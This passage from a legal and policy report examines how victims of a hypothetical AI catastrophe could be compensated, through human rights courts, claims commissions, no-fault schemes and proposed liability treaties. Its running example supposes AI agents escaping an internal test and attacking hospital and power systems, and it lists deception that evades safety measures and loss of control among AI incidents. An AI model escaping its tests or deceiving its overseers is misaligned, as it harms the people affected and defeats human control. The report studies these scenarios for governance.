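The Rio wording on precaution removes an excuse for inaction but does not quite order a government to act. The international lawyer James Crawford read the principle as justifying precautionary regulation. On that reading, it would protect a government from trade claims over its AI restrictions, but would not put a government that did nothing in breach. However, an international tribunal held in 2011 that states sponsoring seabed mining must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" as part of their due diligence. The best reading is probably that precaution raises the effort expected of a state that already has a duty of care.

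Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe before release. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in Pulp Mills. Their proposal also covers only products that companies place on the market, so it would miss agents that escape from an internal test.

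Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to the claim that governments should wait. But Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least costly effective measure, so his position supports safety tests and shutdown controls more readily than a ban.

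**Does the right to life cover uncertain threats?** In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that governments must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. In one of its leading cases, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. That risk was known, whereas the risk of extinction from AI is disputed.

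Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered what rising seas might do in 10 to 15 years. The complaint succeeded on other rights but failed on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to prevent extinction.

The article treats the 2017 Inter-American opinion as extending a state's duty to people abroad whenever a threat to life starts in its territory. Duarte Agostinho shows that this is not the law in Europe. The Human Rights Committee has accepted similar duties in principle, but in Yassin v. Canada, which the article also cites, it rejected a complaint about Canadian companies building in the West Bank because the link to Canada was too weak.

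Victims of a smaller catastrophe would not need most of this argument. Governments already know that AI agents can escape from a test, so the ordinary duty to protect life would be enough, if it covered the victims. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the argument is mainly useful for demanding regulation in advance.

### Who can complain and what they can get

The right to a remedy means that a person whose rights a state has violated must be able to go to an authority that can investigate, stop the violation and order redress. That authority should normally be a national court or regulator. An international body accepts a complaint only after the victim has tried national remedies, unless they are ineffective or unreasonably slow.

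| Body | Who can complain | Result | Complaints against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | People, companies and private associations | Binding judgment, which can include money | No |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | People, through the Inter-American Commission | Binding judgment, which can include money | No, though the commission can make recommendations to the United States |
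| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals | Findings and recommended redress | No |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | Children and their representatives | Findings and recommended redress | No |

The main obstacle for victims of a frontier AI developer is that neither the United States nor China has accepted a human rights court's power to order it to pay.

Awards are also small compared with the losses in a catastrophe. Tătar v. Romania concerned the same gold plant as the Baia Mare cyanide spill. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated the right to private life of a family living near the plant by failing to assess the risks and inform the public, but it awarded the family only their costs. Unlike the family, Hungarian fishermen downstream would first have had to show that they were within Romania's jurisdiction.

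States usually pay what the European Court of Human Rights awards, but they have most resisted the largest awards. In 2014 the court ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus 90 million euros and Russia to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos almost 1.9 billion. Neither state has paid, and Russia left the convention system in 2022. States can more easily ignore the findings of UN human rights committees. After the Human Rights Committee found in 2018 that Canada had violated a migrant's rights by denying her health cover, Canada replied that it disagreed and would take no further action.

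*From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent mechanism for documenting AI harm and more resources for UN bodies to examine it. The UN bodies' findings could supply evidence for a lawsuit elsewhere, but the proposal does not include a source of compensation.

Human rights treaties do not bind companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that has caused harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, but a developer that refused would not break international law. The official commentary states that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad, which weakens the case that states owe a duty to foreign victims. This would matter less if the harm came from a test run on the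 state's own territory.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. Parties must also ensure that developers or users document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people can obtain enough information to challenge what happened. These documentation and information requirements could be the most valuable part of the treaty for a family trying to get a developer's logs.

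Each party to the treaty decides how to provide the remedies. The treaty does not fix any sum of money, create a fund or set up a court. Parties may apply the treaty's rules to private companies or address the risks from those companies in some other way.

The treaty mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Testing agents that can break into hospital systems would arguably meet that condition. The European Union's declaration may be narrower. In it, the EU promises to apply the treaty, mainly through the AI Act, to companies that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU, so the declaration might not cover an internal test that harmed people in Kenya.

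The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs at least four more, including those three. China has not signed.

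### The invented example under this route

Suppose 1,000 patients died in the twenty states because State A had failed to supervise the company. If all the states were European, the patients' families could not take State A to the European Court of Human Rights under the Court's current case law, and they would recover nothing from State A.

If State A had accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, the families would have a better case. They would have to try State A's courts first and then persuade the Inter-American Commission to refer the case. If the court awarded $60,000 for each death, the total would be $60 million, or 0.6 percent of the $10 billion loss. Power companies and private hospitals would get nothing, because the court does not treat companies as having rights.

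A family can most easily bring a claim against its own government, because that government clearly owes duties to people in its territory. It must require hospitals to protect patients' lives, so a family could complain that officials ignored known security holes. Any compensation would then come from one of the injured states.

If State A's army had run the agents, immunity would no longer be an obstacle, but the 2001 ruling on the NATO bombing suggests that the European Court of Human Rights would still reject the complaint. If an unknown person had run an open-weight model in State B, the families would have to show that State B owed them a duty and could have foreseen and prevented the attack.

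Human rights law might help victims more by keeping State A's courts open to them. According to InforMEA, the 2017 opinion requires access to justice without discrimination based on nationality, residence or the location of the damage. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that foreigners who sue in a member state's courts have a right to a fair hearing. If a State A law barred only foreign victims from suing the company, they could challenge it on these grounds. If they won, they could seek a share of the company's 2 billion dollars, which is far more than a human rights court is likely to award.

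## Claims commissions for mass harm

Human rights courts mostly examine complaints one at a time, but a power cut across twenty countries could produce millions of them. A claims commission can handle that many. The largest so far, the UN Compensation Commission, dealt with claims for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It paid every award it made, but this took more than 30 years.

### How the UN Compensation Commission processed claims

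In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council declared Iraq liable under international law for any direct loss from the invasion, including environmental damage. Iraq accepted this as part of the ceasefire terms. Claimants therefore had to prove only that the invasion had directly caused their loss, not that Iraq had broken the law.

Nearly 100 governments submitted claims to the UN Compensation Commission for themselves, their citizens and their companies. UN agencies filed for individuals who could not go through a government, whereas the space convention gives such people no remedy. According to the commission's *The Claims*, it received about 2.69 million claims seeking 352.5 billion dollars. It approved 1.5 million of them and awarded 52.4 billion dollars, 15 percent of the amount sought.

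It divided the claims into six categories:

| Category | Claims | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | $2,500 per person or $5,000 per family |
| B | Serious injury, or the death of a close relative | $2,500 per person, up to $10,000 per family |
| C | Individual losses below $100,000 | Assessed mostly in bulk |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | Assessed on the evidence |
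| E | Companies and public enterprises | Assessed on the evidence |
| F | Governments and international organisations | Assessed on the evidence |

Claimants in category A could receive $4,000, or $8,000 per family, if they agreed not to claim in any other category, which gave them a reason to stay out of the slower categories.

At one hour each, the 2.69 million files would have taken one reviewer about 1,500 working years. For category A, staff instead matched names by computer against border, airline and evacuation records, and accepted a match as proof that the claimant had left. They checked samples of the claims that did not match.

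Category C was harder because people had lost different things. *Claims Against Iraq (Category "C" Claims)* lists computer verification, sample claims and statistical analysis among the methods. The panel used sampling for claims about mental suffering, examining some files closely and applying the results to similar ones. It used statistical models for departure costs and household belongings, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Report and recommendations made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1996). Such a model estimates the usual loss for a person in the claimant's circumstances, so reviewers can concentrate on claims far above it.

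The panel on category C issued its first report in December 1994 and its seventh in June 1999, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Category "C" Claims (Individual Claims for Damages up to US$ 100,000)*. Reports on late claims from Palestinians continued until 2005. The Commission paid individuals with small claims before most companies and governments. By the end of 1999, according to *The United Nations Compensation Commission* (2000), about 1.5 million claimants had received nearly 5 billion dollars, an average of about 3,300 dollars.

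The commission also had general rules on what counted as a direct loss. They covered losses from military operations by either side, from leaving Iraq or Kuwait, from hostage-taking and from the breakdown of civil order, but not losses caused only by the trade embargo against Iraq. Panels could therefore decide the same question once for thousands of people.

### Environmental claims and the oil money

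Iraqi forces had set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells and released oil into the Gulf. Governments had until February 1997 to file environmental claims, about two years longer than individuals had. The commission also paid for monitoring and scientific studies before it decided the main claims, which helped poorer governments prove their losses. It awarded about 5.3 billion of the 85 billion dollars governments sought for environmental damage, or about 6 percent, which was close to the share Costa Rica later recovered from Nicaragua.

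The commission paid the awards from Iraq's oil export revenue. It had very little money for its first five years because Iraq rejected the UN's terms for selling oil until 1996. From then until 2003, most of the money came through the Oil-for-Food programme, under which the UN controlled Iraqi oil sales, according to UN News' *Nearly $1 billion paid out by UN reparations panel*. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the commission's share of oil revenue fell from 30 percent at the start to 3 percent by the end.

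The largest award, 14.7 billion dollars, was for lost Kuwaiti oil production and sales (UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations*). Kuwait received the last 629 million dollars of that award in January 2022, ending a process that had begun more than three decades earlier (UN News' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion*, 2022).

The method sacrificed some fairness. Iraq could comment on the panels' work but did not have the rights of a defendant in court, and ordinary Iraqis, who had not chosen the war, bore the cost while living under sanctions. An AI developer facing thousands of sampled claims would object to similar limits on its defence, probably with better lawyers than Iraq had.

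### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not depend on the Security Council declaring anyone liable. In November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, the United States froze about 12 billion dollars of Iranian assets. Under a settlement that Algeria brokered in January 1981, Iran released the hostages, the United States released most of the money, and American companies had to take their claims against Iran to the new tribunal in The Hague instead of American courts.

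Iran and the United States each appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three. Iran did not admit liability, so claimants had to prove a breach of contract or a seizure of property, as in an ordinary case. 1 billion dollars of the released money went into a security account at a Dutch bank, and Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below 500 million. Americans who won their claims could collect from this account instead of having to find and seize Iranian property in other countries.

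The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal received nearly 4,000 private claims, about 2,800 of them for less than 250,000 dollars. It tried very few of the small ones. In 1990 Iran settled them for 105 million dollars, and an American government commission divided the money among the claimants. Americans recovered more than 2 billion dollars in all. In the 1990s Iran let the account that secured payment of American awards fall below the required minimum. The tribunal held in 2000 that this violated the agreement, but by then most private claimants had been paid.

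Iran accepted these terms because Washington already held its money. Twenty states whose hospitals had lost power would hold very little of State A's.

### Ukraine's register and commission

The compensation mechanism for Ukraine is the closest precedent for an AI catastrophe in one important respect, because the responsible state can veto Security Council action. According to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine*, no modern commission has handled mass individual claims against a permanent member of the Council. The United States and China could also use their vetoes to block an AI commission.

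Ukraine and its supporters bypassed the UN Security Council. In November 2022 a non-binding General Assembly resolution recommended a register of damage, and the Council of Europe created one in May 2023. Since April 2024 people have been able to file claims through Ukraine's government app. The register has 43 categories of claims, 21 of them for individuals.

The register checks whether each claim is admissible but does not value it. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the register had received about 210,000 claims by November 2026. LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) puts the number formally recorded at just over 65,000. The backlog is growing, since Ukrainians filed roughly 32,000 claims between the end of June and mid-November while the register recorded about 7,000. The register expects millions more.

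Claimants in the property categories had asked for 6.4 billion euros by June. Relatives of the dead and survivors of torture do not have to name a sum, because the register's director sees no objective way for them to put a monetary value on such harm. The future commission will have to set those amounts.

In December 2025, states opened for signature a convention creating the International Claims Commission for Ukraine. Under the text published in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026), the commission must work on the basis that Russia is responsible for all damage from its wrongful acts since 24 February 2022. Panels of three experts will recommend decisions, for groups of claims where convenient, and nobody can appeal the final decisions.

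Forty states and the European Union had signed by November 2026, but the convention needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. Ukraine's foreign minister said late that month that it needed 13 more ratifications, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*. That implies it had 12, although RBC-Ukraine's *Реєстр збитків від агресії РФ* reported 11 in early December. Ukrinform's *Claims Commission may issue first decisions in late 2026* reported that a Ukrainian official expected the first decisions by early 2027 at the latest, which now looks far too optimistic.

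Nobody has agreed to pay the awards. Under Article 21 of the convention, Russia is expected to pay and members other than Russia are exempt. National courts cannot enforce the awards unless a member's own law expressly allows it. Russia can join only if it accepts legal responsibility and promises to honour the decisions. European governments have frozen about 210 billion euros of Russian central bank money, most of it in Belgium, but the convention leaves any use of it to a later agreement. In December 2025 EU leaders chose to have the EU borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine rather than lend against those assets.

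### Which conditions would an AI catastrophe meet?

A commission needs a settled answer on liability, a source of money, and a way to judge causation for many claims at once. Only the Iraqi commission had all three from an early stage:

| Body | Liability | Money | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Compensation Commission | Security Council decision | Share of Iraqi oil exports | Listed causes, matching and sampling |
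| Iran–United States tribunal | Decided case by case | Released Iranian assets | Ordinary evidence, with a lump sum for small claims |
| Ukraine's commission | Assumed in the treaty | Not settled | Rules still in draft |

State A's liability would be hard to establish. Most governments agreed that invading Kuwait and Ukraine was illegal, because the UN Charter bans such wars. An accident during a private company's test breaks no comparable rule, so the dispute would be over whether State A had supervised the company with reasonable care. Injured states could write a treaty that assumed State A was responsible, as Ukraine's supporters did with Russia, but the treaty would not bind State A, and the assumption would look much less convincing.

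Claims against the developer are easier to pursue. If its own logs showed that its agents had caused the damage, it might accept liability early, as Sandoz did after the Rhine fire, and ask for a commission to avoid lawsuits in twenty countries.

Funding would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Iraq had lost a war and could not move its oil fields, so the Security Council could take a share of its oil revenue. The twenty states could similarly take a share of what customers in their countries pay the developer. But if the company sold $2 billion of services a year there, a 30 percent share would raise only $600 million. At that rate, covering $8 billion of losses would take more than 13 years. The company could also stop selling there or go bankrupt.

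Freezing State A's reserves would normally violate its immunity. Injured states might defend a freeze as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal step that international law allows against a state that broke the law first. They would then be back to having to prove that State A was at fault, and State A could retaliate.

Causation might be easier to prove in AI cases than in war claims. Power companies record which areas lost supply and for how long, and hospitals know when their systems failed. A commission could match five million addresses against outage records, much as the UN matched names against border records. Investigators would have to prove only once that the agents caused the outages, and every household could rely on that finding.

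Claims for deaths would be harder to decide, because some patients would have died anyway. A commission could estimate the number of extra deaths by comparing deaths during the outage with the normal number, but this would not identify the patients who would otherwise have survived. It might have to pay every family whose relative had needed the failed equipment and died, including some whose relative died of another cause.

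Drafters would also need an equivalent of the embargo rule. A shop that closed because its electricity failed would have a direct loss, while a bank that shut down its own AI services for a month as a precaution would have a weaker claim. A commission that accepted both kinds of claim could run out of money quickly.

### The COVAX scheme, which asked nobody to be at fault

A no-fault scheme pays compensation without a finding of liability. The COVAX vaccine programme had one for 92 poorer countries. People who suffered a serious injury after vaccination could apply directly, without a lawyer or their government's help, and medical reviewers judged whether the vaccine was the likely cause. Payments were lump sums based on the severity of the injury and the country's average income. Anyone who accepted payment gave up the right to sue.

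The companies benefited as well. Tran notes that the threat of lawsuits in many countries could have slowed production or limited supply. An AI scheme could offer developers the same exchange.

The no-fault approach suits the hypothetical case in which nobody can identify the attacker, because victims would only have to prove that an AI agent caused their loss. Traces in the hospital's systems might prove this, even if the trail to the user ended at a rented server.

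A no-fault scheme of this kind would be hard to scale up to a catastrophe. Tran considers such schemes a good model for harm that is individual, accidental and short-term. Vaccine injuries were rare and spread over many months, so a small charge on each donor-funded dose could cover them. At 10 cents a dose, a billion doses raise 100 million dollars, which would pay for 10,000 awards of 10,000 dollars but only 1 percent of the losses in the invented example, where the claims would also arrive all at once. Without an industry levy or government backing, a no-fault scheme would have no money to pay claims, like the commission for Ukraine.

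### The invented example with fixed payments

Suppose the company accepts liability and hands its 2 billion dollars to a commission, which pays individuals and small businesses first. These numbers and payments are invented, apart from the sum for a death, which is the one used for the human rights route:

| Group | Claims | Payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of patients who died | 1,000 | $60,000 | $60 million |
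| Patients with serious injuries | 20,000 | $10,000 | $200 million |
| Small businesses that had to close | 100,000 | $3,000 | $300 million |
| Households without power for over two days | 5,000,000 | $200 | $1 billion |
| Total | 5,121,000 | | $1.56 billion |

If these groups had really lost 3 billion dollars, they would recover an average of 52 cents on the dollar. The remaining 440 million would go to hospitals, power companies and governments, which would recover about 6 cents on the dollar for losses of 7 billion.

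If all claimants instead shared the money in proportion to their accepted claims, each would receive about 23 cents on the dollar, or about 47 dollars for a household. Many households might not bother to apply for that amount. But paying households first leaves hospitals with much less money, and some hospitals might have to cut services to the same people who received the payments.

If outage records automatically confirmed 90 percent of the 5 million household claims, 500,000 would remain. A staff of 140 could check those in a year, spending half an hour on each, so the commission could pay most families long before a court decided who was negligent.

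State A could also contribute without admitting fault, as the Soviet Union did when it paid for Cosmos 954. If it contributed 3 billion dollars in return for the twenty states promising to drop their claims, the fixed payments would stay the same and the hospitals, power companies and governments would recover 49 cents on the dollar. That is a much better result than most of the legal routes offer, but State A would have to want to settle.

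If an unknown person had used an open-weight model, the company's 2 billion dollars would not be available. The twenty states could still fund the fixed payments for about 78 million dollars each, but they would be compensating their own citizens with their own taxes.

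## Proposals for an AI liability treaty and the obstacles to one

A treaty could decide in advance who would pay a claims commission's awards after an AI catastrophe. No published proposal appears to contain draft articles on compensation. Most researchers who write about international AI agreements focus on preventing harm, and the few who discuss liability mostly offer only principles.

### Treaty proposals

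Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, found that very few proposals for governing AI discussed what kind of treaty to use or how to design it. The detailed drafts deal with prevention. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted treaty articles that would ban states from developing AI systems above a set amount of computing power and make them regulate developers above a "danger" threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023, with headings for topics such as risk thresholds, auditing and verification but none for compensation. They recommend a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes audit the most powerful models and pause their development.

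The proposal that comes closest to a liability treaty is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It suggests a framework convention, which commits states to general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The first protocol would cover AI safety. Under it, an international agency would write a legal framework for the liability of AI developers, AI users and the companies that supply computing power, and would recommend matching national laws. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states and recommend remedies or penalties to a political council. It could also hear cases from countries without adequate liability law, which would help victims there.

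Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave the choice of a liability standard, cap and fund to a later stage. This is risky, because the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste also negotiated liability after the main treaty, and their protocol is still not in force.

The plan would also create a new kind of defendant, a joint international laboratory that alone could develop the riskiest systems the protocol still allowed. If the laboratory's agents escaped, victims would have no company or single home state to sue. Under the Space Liability Convention, when an international organisation launches a spacecraft, the organisation and those of its members that have joined the convention are all liable, and the claimant must claim against the organisation first. An AI protocol could copy this rule, so that the states founding the laboratory would accept liability for its accidents.

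Tran compares vaccine, nuclear and other compensation schemes but proposes no design, because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so high. However, Tran suggests that a workable system would probably combine strict liability, pooled compensation, a designated liable party and risk-sharing between states.

*Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024) is a draft by the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group of the Internet Governance Forum (a UN discussion body). The group prefers common principles to a model law. It would place more responsibility on the developers of underlying models than on the firms that build on them, and mentions specialised courts as an option. It wants countries to coordinate because companies could otherwise move to the countries with the weakest laws.

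The group's own survey suggests that coordination is a long way off. The European Union had done the most work on AI liability, while most other countries were at an early stage. The African Union's AI strategy calls for accountability but contains no liability framework, and a 2024 white paper by Japan's ruling party did not mention liability. Even the EU never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive, although it revised its rules on defective products.

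### National schemes that other countries could copy

Some national proposals are more specific than the treaty proposals. A South Korean bill from 2023 would have made operators of high-risk AI liable for harm to users if they broke its rules on risk assessment and human oversight. It would have exempted defects that nobody could have anticipated given the state of science. That exemption might well cover an AI agent's escape through an unknown flaw, and any hospitals the agent attacked might not count as users.

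Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that if a catastrophe caused more damage than the responsible frontier developer could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in shares that reflected how risky each one was. Regulators could estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman expects the firms to monitor each other as a result, and perhaps to share safety technology or insure themselves jointly.

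American reactor owners already have a similar arrangement. If an accident exhausted the operator's private insurance, they would owe up to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across roughly 95 reactors. Frontier AI has far fewer firms to share the cost, so each would owe much more. Competition authorities might also worry about close cooperation between rivals. A national law of this kind would help foreign victims only if it let them claim compensation.

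**Catastrophe bonds** would raise the money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money for payouts, and the investors lose it. Developers rated riskier on an independent safety index would pay a higher return.

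The proposal assumes that the expected annual loss is 2 percent of the money held, and that investors want an additional return of four to six times that. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the money held each year. If five developers each spent 10 million dollars a year, they could support a fund of 350 to 500 million dollars. With government mandates and more confident investors, the market might reach 3 to 5 billion dollars.

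The 2 percent figure is a guess because there are no past AI catastrophes to base it on. At a yearly cost of 12 percent, the developers would pay more than the full amount of the cover within nine years. They could set that money aside instead, but the bonds would provide the full sum from the first day. Investors may also dislike the bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares at the same time.

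The bond contract would have to define what releases the money:

- A court award is accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, is fast but hard to define well.
- A total of AI losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but it gives each developer less reason to be careful.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how payouts can be delayed. They released about 196 million dollars for poor countries in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had declared Covid-19 a pandemic, and critics blamed the bonds' complicated conditions.

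The proposals leave most of the main questions open:

| Proposal | Liable party | Standard | Cap | Fund | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues (treaty) | Developers, users and computing suppliers | Left to an agency | Not specified | Not specified | International adjudicator |
| Tran (comparison) | One designated party, not chosen | Probably strict | Not specified | Pooled, no amount | Not specified |
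| Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (principles) | Mainly developers of underlying models | Not chosen | Not specified | Not specified | Perhaps specialised courts |
| Friedman (national) | Responsible firm, then its competitors | Existing law | Not specified | Competitors pay after the event | Not specified |
| AI Frontiers (national) | Developer that issues the bond | Existing law | The money investors put in | $350–500 million at first | Depends on the payout condition |

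### Defining an AI incident

A treaty would have to define the events it covers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a standard definition of a critical AI safety incident. It would include theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and significant loss of control.

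This list suits a duty to report, because an unnecessary report does little harm. It would not work for compensation, because stolen parameters may hurt nobody for years and "behaviour outside intended limits" could cover a chatbot that invents a legal citation. A liability treaty should instead apply only above a threshold of damage, for example at least 100 million dollars of loss in two or more countries. That would also exclude the slow harms that Tran discusses, such as biased decisions and cultural erosion, which are real but almost impossible to trace to one developer.

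Attacks in which people use AI as a tool are harder to classify. If a criminal gang uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its fraudulent emails, few people would call the result an AI catastrophe. A reasonable rule might cover an attack only if the AI system itself entered or altered the victims' computers. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would qualify, because AI carried out most of the operation.

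Many proposals identify dangerous systems by the computing power used to train them, but they disagree on the amount. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold at 10²¹ operations. According to GCSP, newer national rules and drafts are converging on 10²⁶ or more, which is at least 100,000 times higher. Better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so researchers want to revise the thresholds regularly, and some want to do so every couple of months, but liability treaties have usually taken years to enter into force. The treaty could use a computing threshold to decide which developers must buy insurance, but it should not use one to decide which victims can claim, since a hospital can suffer the same damage from a small model as from a large one.

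### Choosing who is liable

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence cites options that the European Parliament's research service recommended for further study. One is to presume that every company in the supply chain is equally liable. If a developer, a cloud host, a firm that adapted the model and a firm that used it split $10 billion in damages equally, a start-up among them could not pay its $2.5 billion, and victims would lose most of that share. Other options would protect small firms or place more of the burden on dominant companies at the start of the chain. Victims would then be more likely to be paid, but a large developer might have to pay for a customer's carelessness.

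The user of an open-weight model may be impossible to trace. The EU's revised product rules do not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which might exempt a model that a company gives away. Car insurance is a better precedent. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, and in Germany insurers pay for it. AI developers and cloud companies could similarly finance a body that compensates victims of untraced AI users.

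The objection is that careful developers would pay for attacks carried out with models that their competitors had given away. Requiring developers that publish their most capable models to contribute more would make the arrangement fairer, but it would also discourage them from publishing models that benefit researchers and smaller firms.

### Losses that nobody could pay

Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone could use AI to spread an even more destructive virus. A $500 million bond would cover about 0.003 percent of that, and the $15 billion that American reactor owners have promised would cover about 0.1 percent. Sharing liability among AI developers would add little, because the bill would bankrupt all of them. After a catastrophe of that size, governments would have to support their own populations through taxes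 and borrowing, and a treaty could do little more than decide which victims were paid first from the available money.

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to avoid causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. As a partial solution, the American law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

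A treaty could make developers pay for the expected loss from a worse outcome as well as for the damage they caused. If a test caused $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the expected loss from the worse outcome would be $100 million, so the developer would owe $110 million. The extra $100 million could go into a compensation fund. However, nobody can calculate the 1 in 10,000 probability, and a developer would dispute any number a court chose. The approach also departs from the usual rule that international compensation should match the actual loss.

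### Secrecy

Victims need evidence that governments and companies may refuse to disclose. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not require a party to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. If an AI liability treaty had the same exemption, an army that let its AI agents escape during a test could withhold the evidence by classifying the test. A private developer with a defence contract might claim the exemption too. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the convention also sets out no particular sanctions for governments that fail to comply.

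Chinese law is also an obstacle, because companies need official approval before they give a foreign court data stored in China. A treaty could not force a government to open its files, but it could borrow from the EU's revised product rules, under which a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. An injured state with credible evidence pointing to a developer would then win unless the developer produced its logs. Governments would probably resist this for military systems.

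### What governments agreed in 2026

GCSP describes a narrow agreement among the major powers. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. China, the United Arab Emirates, the EU and several American states have also developed rules or frameworks for testing or for reporting serious incidents.

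In September the United States and China agreed on their AI incident hotline. Axios reported that they had also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". Neither government has announced that compensation is on the agenda.

The United Nations offers a wider forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. Every government can take part, including the many that have no frontier developers, but the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its mandate mentions accountability but not liability.

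Governments have found it easiest to cooperate against outsiders. The May protocol concerns terrorists, whom both Washington and Beijing want to stop. A liability treaty would mostly concern accidents by their own companies, and each government would have to promise to compensate its rival's citizens. Tran also warns of a race to the bottom if public money covers AI losses. A government could attract developers with weak rules while other countries helped pay for the accidents.

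GCSP argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures. Aviation gives some hope for a liability treaty, because states agreed on airlines' liability to passengers in 1929, 15 years before the convention that set up today's international civil aviation system. The 1929 treaty spared passengers from having to prove negligence, but it also capped what young airlines could owe, and a similar cap could appeal to AI developers.

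A serious accident could also make a treaty more likely. Tran suggests that extreme danger may briefly make governments willing to accept binding limits, much as financial crises have led them to give more power to the International Monetary Fund. Draft articles would be useful then, even if no government wanted them beforehand.

### Agreements that could come before a full treaty

**Market access.** Countries that import AI could agree to require proof of insurance from foreign developers, even without a common fund. The EU already has part of this system. Foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, and under the revised product liability rules, people harmed by a foreign product can claim against its importer or the manufacturer's representative.

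The group would have to be large. If it required 1 billion dollars of cover, and that cover cost as much as a catastrophe bond, a developer would pay 100 to 140 million dollars a year. That is less than 1 percent of sales for a company that sells 20 billion dollars a year in its members' markets, but a company that sells 200 million there would probably leave. The members would also have to apply the rule to their own developers, to be fair and to respect their trade commitments.

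Governments could also require AI developers based in their countries to carry insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for this, according to a Financial Times article that Tran cites. In the 1950s, private insurers in the United States were unwilling to carry the whole risk of nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators bought as much private cover as the market would sell, about 50 to 65 million dollars, and the federal government guaranteed a further amount. Without a government guarantee, private insurers would probably offer similarly modest cover for AI.

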